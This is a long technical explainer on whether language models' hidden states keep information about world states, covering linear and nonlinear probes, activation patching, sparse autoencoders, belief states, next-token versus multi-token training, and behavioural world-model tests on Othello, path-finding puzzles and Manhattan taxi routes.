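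They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes on the trained model misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained copy. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the model's best layer, but about 26% on the untrained copy, so the probes evidently couldn't compute the flips themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

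A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model weights but relabeled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the new labels, compared with 75.0% with the old ones.

The earlier valve example with two coordinates explains the jump. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour depends on ownership and turn in the same exclusive-or pattern that a logistic probe couldn't read. The 75% is also about what a probe would score with no information about colour. Roughly 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

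Othello-GPT's representation of the board was first judged nonlinear, then linear once the probe's labels changed from colours to "mine" and "yours". The model itself had not changed. Had Li and colleagues tried only linear probes with colour labels, they might reasonably have concluded that it had barely learned the board. For a plant's log, nobody knows in advance which labels would work as "mine" and "yours" did. A probe can also fail because it had too few training examples, or because the experimenter looked at the wrong layer or position. Timing matters too. In Othello-GPT, probes of moderate size read a square most accurately when it had been in its current state for a while, but not for too long.

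*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. Othello is still a favourable case, because the transcript fully determines the board and the legal moves depend on the board at every turn.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe may read a property that the model doesn't use, such as the valve coordinate with an output weight of zero. To find out whether the model uses a property, an experimenter has to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

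Li and colleagues did this by editing single squares. They chose a square, say a white disc to turn black, and adjusted the hidden state h by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black:

h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's loss for the altered board and α is the step size. The update changes the hidden state while the probe's weights stay fixed. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also used unedited information and partly restored the original colour, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the model's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing ones. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is stronger evidence because those positions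 can't have appeared in training.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect, with an average of 0.10 errors, by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state. They also found that late in the game, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board state, so it probably has simpler methods for when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions, which suggests that it uses both that representation and the simpler methods.

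Elazar and colleagues use a method called amnesic probing, which erases a property instead of editing it. They train a linear probe for the property, remove the directions it relies on from every hidden state, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the same answer. The model then predicts words from the altered states. Because removing any directions does some damage, they separately remove the same number of random directions for comparison. They tested BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words in a text, not to predict the next one. Before any directions were removed, BERT correctly identified about 94% of words when all of them were visible.

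| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The probe for phrase starts was far more accurate than always guessing the same answer (59%), yet erasing the information it read did not harm BERT's performance. Detailed parts of speech were about as easy to read, but BERT depended on them heavily. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

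Erasing a property may also remove others correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, which suggests that little else important was missing. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can find, and a model might use the rest. A property that is useless at the last layer may also be useful in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%.

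Activation patching needs no probe. The experimenter runs the model on two logs that differ only in whether the valve is open or shut, and saves a hidden state from the "shut" run. During the "open" run, the experimenter replaces the hidden state at the same layer and token position with the saved one. If the answer changes to "shut", the saved state contains something that affects the answer. Any other difference between the logs could also change the answer, because the patch transfers the whole state.

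*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with probes in two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To check this, the experimenters trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

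### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Probes need labels, so they can find only properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of candidate features from hidden states without any labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of numbers z, called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction ĥ. A common training objective is to minimise

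‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most latents at zero. Researchers hope each latent will match one recognisable concept, such as a shut valve.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these latents make better detectors than ordinary probes. On each of their 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma 2 9B, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on 16 or 128 of them. They compared these autoencoder probes with five standard methods applied directly to the hidden states, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, as a practitioner would, with and without the autoencoder probes among the options. With ample, balanced data, including the autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average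 score. Including them also gave no meaningful advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where ready-made concepts should have helped most. Overall, the autoencoder probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets.

Latents also transferred poorly to new contexts. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the win rate to 19.6%, but the rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines included a plain probe that could also draw on all tokens. Autoencoders did help to find faults in datasets. A latent for ungrammatical text exposed many wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset. Logistic regression also found such errors, but the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

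Newer designs haven't changed this much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces one that beats earlier autoencoders on a standard benchmark but is only marginally better on the same 113 datasets. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar gap in a physics model. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for that property.

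Part of the trouble may be that the reconstruction leaves information out. Suppose the valve's position accounts for 1% of the variance in the hidden states. An autoencoder could drop it completely and still explain 99% of the variance, even if a linear probe on the original states reads the position perfectly. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same sparsity while each preserves a property that the other distorts more. In the paper's experiments on GPT-2 small, training autoencoders with an added penalty for changing what linear probes can read reduced that distortion by about 11% with no loss in reconstruction quality. But in a separate test on a Pythia model, probes restricted to a few latents did no better.

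In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost always the most frequent ones. If real hidden states behave the same way, a feature for a rare but dangerous event is among the most likely to be missed. The researchers also trained autoencoders on real models while holding the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. On a test of how well a few latents detect known concepts, these autoencoders scored 0.69 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, and when labels exist, a plain probe on the original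 hidden states is the better first test.

Each of the four kinds of loss calls for a different test:

| Kind of loss | Test | Result that points to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text never contained the fact | Simulate pairs of situations that differ in the fact, and compare their texts | The texts are identical |
| Different texts produce the same hidden state | Measure the distance between the two states at the precision the hardware uses | The distance is zero |
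| A simple decoder can't read the fact | Compare simple and stronger probes against the baselines and controls, and try other labels | The simple probe stays near its baselines, while a stronger one clearly beats its own |
| The model doesn't use the fact | Edit, erase or patch the fact in the hidden states | A probe reads the fact, but changing it affects the answer no more than a random change of the same size |

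## Why predicting one token at a time can merge different states

Next-token prediction can lead a model to represent different situations the same way, because the same word may come next in both. Suppose two plant logs end with "The pump is", and "running" is equally likely to follow in each, but two pages earlier one log recorded an open valve and the other a shut one. The output layer doesn't need information about the valve to predict the next word, so a model could compute the same final hidden state for both logs and still predict that word as well as possible. Whether trained models do so depends on how the valve's position affects later words, and on what other ways the model has to retrieve it.

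### What a summary has to preserve

Let z be a vector that a model computes from the text so far. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, calls z predictive sufficient if it determines the correct probabilities for the next token:

P(next token | z) = P(next token | text so far)

A belief state has to do the same for everything that follows. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, define it as a vector from which some random procedure can produce the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities:

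P(all later tokens | z) = P(all later tokens | text so far)

Every belief state is sufficient to predict the next token, but not every vector sufficient for that is a belief state. Neither has to preserve the whole text, since even a belief state can drop any detail that makes no difference to later tokens.

The chain rule, which builds the probability of a whole text from next-token probabilities, doesn't remove this difference. It constrains the series of predictions but doesn't determine what any single hidden state contains, because the model computes a new hidden state for each prediction and can use all the preceding text each time.

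### Five positions on a line

A piece stands on one of five positions in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. Each text gives the starting position and then a list of moves, where L is a step left, R is a step right and "stay" is no step. At every turn, a program picks one of the legal moves with equal probability. A step off either end is illegal. In the table, LL means that the next two tokens are both L, and RR means that they are both R.

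| Position | P(L) | P(stay) | P(R) | P(LL) | P(RR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

All three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so the next token has the same distribution at each. Grouping the positions by the next tokens they allow gives the next-token partition {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5}. A hidden state that records only the group is enough to predict the next token perfectly.

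A single state for positions 2, 3 and 4 isn't enough to predict the next two tokens. From position 2, the first L takes the piece to the left end, so a second L is illegal and P(LL) is 0. From position 3 or 4, both steps are legal and P(LL) is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. P(RR) distinguishes position 4 from the other two in the same way. A belief state therefore has to distinguish all three positions.

Suppose a model keeps only the group and can't look back at the text. In the long run the piece is equally often at 2, 3 and 4, so after an L from this group it is equally likely to be at 1, 2 or 3. The model's best prediction gives another L a probability of (0 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 2/9, even when the piece is at position 1 and L is illegal. Compared with tracking the exact position, merging the three positions doesn't change the loss on the first L, but it raises the loss on the token after it by about 0.15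 bits on average.

### Why a transformer can go either way

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size working memory. If it merges positions 2, 3 and 4, it cannot separate them again, so training penalises the merger directly.

A transformer can avoid the penalty without storing the position. The piece's position is the starting position plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. Attention gives each hidden state access to all the earlier moves, so the model can count them again at every step. An earlier hidden state therefore doesn't need to contain the position the piece had at that step.

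There are still reasons to expect training to keep the exact position. The pre-cached part of the gradient favors hidden states that help later predictions, so it can favor storing a running count if that makes later counting easier. The model also has to distinguish position 2 from position 1, where the legal moves differ. The obvious way to do that is to count, which also gives the exact position. The last layers may then discard it, since at that point they mainly serve to predict the next token.

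A transformer's hidden states for different texts are almost never exactly equal. We therefore call two states merged when the difference between them is too small for the hardware to represent, or when a simple decoder can't recover it.

### A perfect predictor without a belief state

Hu and colleagues prove that a model can predict next tokens correctly without forming belief states, a fact they describe as already well known. Their counterexample has only two possible sequences, ACA and BCB, each with probability one half. They construct a predictor by hand that computes the same vector after "A" as after "B", because C follows both. After "AC" and "BC", it uses the first letter of the input again to compute two different vectors, from which the output layer predicts A and B respectively.

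This predictor has a loss of 1 bit on the first letter and 0 on the others, which is the lowest possible. Yet you can't tell from its vector after the first letter how the sequence will end. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. In a problem this small, a network might easily represent A and B differently.

Hu and colleagues extend the result to multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens from one hidden state, each through its own output. In this example, the possible sequences are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The two letters after D are the same, and the two after S are different. Each letter is equally likely to be A or B in both cases, so separate predictions for the two letters are identical after D and S, even though D is followed by AA or BB and S by AB or BA. On the five-position line, separate predictions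 would be enough to distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4, because the chance that the second token ahead is L is 2/9, 3/9 and 3.5/9 respectively.

In the Belief State Transformer, one encoder reads the beginning of a text forwards, and another reads the end backwards. From the two resulting vectors, the model predicts both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If it predicts both perfectly, someone with only the vector for the beginning could sample the last token of the text, feed it to the backward encoder, sample the token before it, and continue until they had filled in the whole future. The vector for the beginning is therefore guaranteed to be a belief state. The drawback is that a text of T tokens has on the order of T² pairs of beginnings and ends to train on.

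### Evidence that training keeps more than the next token needs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences for which they could calculate the correct belief state. A hidden Markov model generated each sequence. Such a process moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens assigns each state a probability, and updates the list η of these probabilities after each token x:

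η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states η form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final hidden states to η, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training and also appeared for inputs the fit hadn't used. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

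In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already reflect the belief state, so the process can't show whether a model keeps more than next-token information. The second process can, because its belief states differ in ways that next-token probabilities don't always reflect. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. Once an observer knows where each triple starts, the first bit doesn't affect the prediction for the second, but it helps determine the third. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions.

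Shai and colleagues couldn't recover these belief states with a linear map from the final layer alone, but they could from the hidden states of all layers together. Distances between the recovered states closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept distinctions that it didn't need for predicting the next token, but a linear map could no longer recover them at the final layer, and a linear probe of that layer alone would have missed them. This is a very favourable case, though, because the process uses the stored bit again within two tokens in every triple, while a plant's log may not depend on a valve's position for pages.

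*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect long-range structure. It considers a distinguisher, a program that reads a text and the k tokens that follow and classifies those tokens as real or model-generated. On the five-position line, a distinguisher could track the piece and flag every illegal move. The paper proves that minimising next-token loss can produce a model that no distinguisher of limited size can tell from the real source by more than a chosen margin ε.

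The proof shows that any successful distinguisher can be used to improve the model. If a distinguisher flags the model's continuations more often than real ones by a margin α, lowering the probability of the flagged continuations reduces the loss per token by at least α²/4k, where k is the window length in tokens. The training procedure can therefore rule out successful distinguishers without finding them, by comparing two models, one slightly larger than the other. If the larger model lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher achieves a margin of ε against the smaller one, because otherwise the larger model could have used it to lower the loss further. For a margin of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, this threshold is 0.00025.

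The conditions are strong:

- The models are RNNs, and training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, which gradient descent may not do.
- The distinguisher is itself an RNN with limited size and running time, and sees at most k new tokens.
- The margin is an average over texts from the training distribution, so the model may do badly after unusual beginnings.
- The bound on the model's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially.

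Cao and Vempala also give an example where next-token prediction is much harder than writing the text. A program can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write a sentence giving the product followed by its factors. A model that predicts this sentence from left to right has to factor the product.

The theorem is about a model's outputs, so what it implies about hidden states depends on the architecture. An RNN carries information forward only in its hidden state, so that state must contain whatever the next k tokens depend on. A transformer could produce the same good continuations by attending to earlier tokens at each step, without holding a belief state at any single position.

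### When the useful signal disappears

Other experiments show next-token training failing to produce a computation that the task plainly needs. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a path-finding puzzle called the path-star task. Several separate arms lead out from a central node, and the model has to give the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. A tiny version might be:

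- steps, in random order: 3→9, 7→5, 5→2, 7→3
- start: 7
- goal: 2
- answer: 7, 5, 2

The easy way to solve it is to work backwards. The step into 2 comes from 5, and the step into 5 comes from 7, so the path starts with 5. But during training the model sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. Once it has seen 5, it can predict the next token by finding the step that starts at 5 and copying the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

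The cheat works for every node except the first one after the start, where the model has to choose an arm. The model then has to learn that choice from a single token per puzzle. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarises the result as too little gradient signal for the one decision that matters. Both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture that compresses the past into a fixed-size state, failed even on new puzzles of the kind they had trained on. In the replication by Hu and colleagues, a model with ordinary next-token training gave the correct path no more often than it would have by picking an arm at random.

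Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time, but a program that checks and backtracks could still recover a good answer. In the path-star task, the model never learns to choose the right arm, so such a program would have no good answer to recover.

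Hu and colleagues explain why the lost signal is so hard to replace. They build puzzles with two arms that cross over wherever a string of bits contains a 1. Which arm reaches the goal depends on parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so a model that always chooses the right first node has also learned parity. Gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning parity because a partial rule that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing.

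Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried training the model to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct answer, which removes the cheat. This worked in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the success was inconsistent but still counts it as further evidence that training on the correct prefix is the problem.

The path-star task is only indirect evidence that next-token prediction merges states, because the prompt lists every step and the goal, and the model can attend to all of it. The model fails to learn the computation that would make this information usable. To someone reading its hidden state at the start node, though, this looks much the same as if the model had lost the information about the goal.

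### Probes for later tokens

A direct way to measure how much a hidden state encodes about later tokens is to train a probe on it to predict the token k places ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, did this for open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. On continuations of ordinary text, their linear probes became steadily less accurate as k increased. At every layer of all three models tested, accuracy eight tokens ahead matched that of a baseline that used only token frequency.

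That result suggests a short horizon, but it doesn't rule out a belief state. Each probe had a weight for every pair of hidden coordinate and vocabulary entry but trained on continuations of only 1,000 texts, so it may have had too little data to find a weak signal. A belief state also contains the odds of many possible futures, and using these to predict the word eight places ahead may take a long calculation that a linear probe can't do.

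The same models encoded more about tokens further ahead when a task required it. Ma and Rui had them complete rhyming couplets, where a first line ending in "fright" might be followed by one ending in "night". At the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme, probes predicted the rhyming word far better than probes had predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. The effect was clearest in the larger models.

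Activation patching then showed that most of the models didn't use this information. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the most effective layer switched 63% of completions to the other rhyme (95% interval: 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none switched, whichever layer was patched. Those models did change their rhyme when the researchers patched the last word of the first line, so they were evidently attending back to "fright" when they needed the rhyme. This fits the five-position example, in which a transformer can produce text that depends on the distant past without relying on a summary at the latest position.

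Models also predict later text when the next token depends on it. Choosing between "a" and "an", for example, requires some idea of the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that a simple probe can read a forecast of that word from the late layers when the model is choosing the article.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) compresses groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and measures the mutual information between codes for the prompt and codes for later text. It uses this method instead of predicting particular words because a probe's loss depends partly on how hard its target is to predict. How far ahead the information extended again depended on the task. Hidden states before the answer contained information about tokens well beyond the next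 one when the task required it, but for local grammar the information was mostly about the next token. Training on several future tokens reduced this focus on the next token only modestly. Because the codes are coarse, these results support comparisons between settings but can't show that a particular fact is missing.

*LightMTP* (2026) compares training objectives more directly. It uses linear probes to predict tokens 1 to 20 places ahead on educational web pages from the last hidden states of models trained with different objectives. Probes on every model trained to predict several future tokens did better on later tokens than probes on the next-token model, but often did somewhat worse on the very next token. Next-token training therefore leaves the final hidden state without some readable information about later text that a different objective can add.

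### Training a model to predict its own next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose an objective called NextLat that aims at belief states without a second encoder. Alongside the transformer they train a small transition network f. It takes the final hidden state h_t and the token that came next, and predicts the final hidden state at that next token. For an ordinary transformer, their two conditions are:

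- Next-token consistency: the output layer, given h_t, produces the correct probabilities for x_t+1.
- Transition consistency: f(h_t, x_t+1) = h_t+1.

If both conditions hold exactly, h_t is a belief state, meaning that h_t alone is enough to generate the rest of the text with the right probabilities. The output layer can sample a next token from h_t, and the transition network can compute the next hidden state from h_t and that token. These two steps can be repeated until the text ends.

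The five-position line shows how this prevents a merger. An L from position 2 leads to position 1, where L is illegal, while an L from position 3 leads to position 2, where L is legal. Next-token consistency therefore requires different hidden states after the two moves. If positions 2 and 3 had the same hidden state, the transition network would receive the same input for both moves and couldn't produce two different outputs, so at least one condition would fail. Hu and colleagues' perfect predictor for ACA and BCB fails transition consistency for the same reason.

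Training only approximates the conditions, by minimising

L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL

L_token is the usual cross-entropy loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the other terms. L_state measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states, averaged over d steps in which the transition network runs on its own outputs. L_KL measures how far the predicted state's next-token probabilities are from those of the actual state. The guarantee holds even when d = 1, but longer runs give more training signal. After training, the transformer can run without the transition network.

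A low value of either L_state or L_token is little evidence that the other is low. A model could make L_state zero by computing the same hidden state for every text, but Hong shows that its next-token predictions would then be no better than guessing from word frequencies. L_token works against this collapse. Teoh and colleagues also treat the actual next state as a fixed target, so training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Hong also shows that a perfect next-token predictor may contain directions that the output layer ignores and along which errors grow with every step the transition network takes by itself.

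Teoh and colleagues compared NextLat with next-token and multi-token prediction on several tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 because 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Another task uses random taxi routes through Manhattan, with forced detours at test time.

| Test | Next-token | Multi-token | NextLat |
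| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, d = 1 | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Countdown, d = 8 | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Valid taxi routes despite detours, d = 8 | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of eight language benchmarks, d = 2 | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |
| Perplexity on web text, d = 2 (lower is better) | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |

Next-token prediction has no d, so its Countdown score is the same in both rows. In the last two rows, which are for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain in accuracy is tiny, and NextLat predicts the next token slightly worse than ordinary training does.

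On the path-star task, NextLat solved close to 100% of puzzles of all three sizes. The Belief State Transformer solved the two smaller sizes but began to fail on the largest, which had seven arms. Hu and colleagues had reported success on all of their puzzles. However, they trained on 8 million examples with 50 node labels, while Teoh and colleagues used 200,000 examples with 100 labels. In models trained on simple children's stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead best from NextLat's hidden states.

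The 1.3-billion-parameter model gives clearer evidence about what one hidden state contains. Starting from a single state, the small transition network drafted several tokens by itself, and the full transformer then checked them. With d = 2, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens beyond the next one on Wikipedia text. The average for multi-token prediction was 1.72, but its design limited it to two.

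### What a gain from a new objective proves

NextLat changes several things about training at once, so these results could have explanations other than the simplest one, which is that next-token training had lost information that NextLat preserved. Ordinary training provides one correct answer per token, while NextLat also provides a vector to match. That extra signal could help a model learn any difficult computation from limited data, whether or not its hidden states had previously merged different states. Teoh and colleagues themselves give data efficiency as one reason for the success on path-star puzzles.

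The Countdown scores fit this explanation quite well. Hu and colleagues proved that multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee belief states. With d = 8, it still came within 1.4 points of NextLat, which guarantees them in the ideal case, so most of the gain at that distance doesn't seem to depend on the guarantee. NextLat also improved Mamba on the path-star task. Mamba already has to compress the past because it can't look back at earlier tokens, so a lack of pressure to compress can't be the whole explanation there.

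A training objective can also make a model treat different states as too similar. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a minimal linear model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. With next-token training, it learned only the steps it had seen. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened A→D, a step on neither path, because C and D both lead to E. Predicting distant tokens better therefore doesn't prove that a model represents the world more accurately.

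Some evidence isolates part of the cause. When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward encoder or the prediction of previous tokens from the Belief State Transformer, it went back to choosing arms at random, so it needs both to solve those puzzles. But this result concerns what a model learns, and it doesn't show that an ordinary model's hidden states lack the information.

To test whether next-token training merged the positions, an experimenter would have to probe every layer of both the ordinary model and the NextLat model for the same state, such as the piece's position on the line. A third model could be trained to match hidden states from unrelated texts, which would add just as many targets but no information about the future. If the third model improved as much as NextLat, the extra targets would be enough to explain the gain. If only NextLat improved, and the position was readable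 in its hidden states but not in the ordinary model's, the case that next-token training had merged the positions would be much stronger.

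## Testing whether a model tells states apart

A probe can show that information about a state can be read from a model's hidden states, but not that the model treats different states differently. Two behavioural tests check for this using only the model's outputs. One compares the continuations a model allows after different histories. The other fine-tunes the model on many small made-up tasks and compares its predictions afterwards. With both tests, researchers at Harvard and MIT found models that predict legal next tokens almost perfectly but handle the underlying states badly. It is less clear what these failures imply about the information in the hidden states.

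### Why checking the next token isn't enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds with a finite number of states, in which each legal token leads from one state to exactly one other. These worlds are called deterministic finite automata, and they include board games and street maps. A model that allowed exactly the legal tokens after every history would also allow exactly the legal sequences of any length. But a model whose top prediction is legal nearly 100% of the time has not necessarily come close to recovering the rules.

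Their counterexample is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose there are 1,000 rows, and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every turn without using the board. Its predictions are still legal in more than 99% of states.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem suggests a better test. If two states are different, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many tokens long, so a test of only the next token can miss the difference.

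### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states is the set of minimal continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second. A continuation is minimal if every shorter beginning of it is legal from both states.

On a Connect 4 board with two columns and two rows, we can write each move as the number of its column. After the history "1" or "2", both columns are still open, so the legal next moves are the same. The boundary between these two states consists of the continuations 22, 122 and 212. Each is legal after "1", but after "2" it would put a third disc in column 2.

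The test computes the same kind of set from the model's outputs. A model accepts a token if it gives it a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1% for their main results. Let B be the true boundary and D all the continuations that are legal only from the first state. Let B_m and D_m be the corresponding sets according to the model. Then

- boundary recall = |B ∩ D_m| / |B|
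- boundary precision = |B_m ∩ D| / |B_m|

The distinction metrics average these two ratios over pairs of different states. The compression metric uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary for each pair is empty, so the model gets a precision of 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model uses only the last two moves and rejects only a third consecutive disc in the same column. It correctly accepts 22 after "1" and rejects it after "2". But it accepts 122 and 212 after both histories, so its recall is 1/3, while its precision is 1. The histories "12" and "21" lead to the same board, but the model accepts 22 after "21" and rejects it after "12", so it fails the compression test on this pair.

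Low distinction recall can be a sign that a model has merged different states. A compression failure is the opposite error, in which the model treats one state as two.

### A model of Manhattan taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers they had trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. The real street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each model was trained on one of three kinds of routes between real pickup and dropoff points: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to imitate traffic, or random walks. The best model for plain shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the best models for the other two kinds of routes had 1.5 billion each.

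On origins and destinations that were new to them as a pair, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. The other scores were:

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
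| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model hardly ever merged different states, but it failed the compression test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, its compression score was 100%, so the failures appeared only over longer continuations. The test is also strict, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the model's turns are wrong. For two histories that lead to the same state, it samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history, and the pair fails if the model rejects a single turn in them after the other.

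The low distinction scores of the other two models are harder to interpret, because a legal turn away from the destination almost never appears in a corpus of shortest paths. A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would give such a turn a probability below 1%, so its recall would fall even if it represented the taxi's location exactly. The linear probes found the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

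Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They had the model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, and about a fifth of the routes were invalid. Wherever a route was valid, they kept the real streets. When a route took an impossible turn, their algorithm added whichever false street made the largest number of the following turns possible. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers mislabelled turns at random in correct routes, at the same error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors must have had a pattern.

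In the last experiment, a program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. When the program replaced 1% of turns, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and when it replaced 10%, the share fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when the program replaced half of its turns, and 74% of the time when it replaced three quarters.

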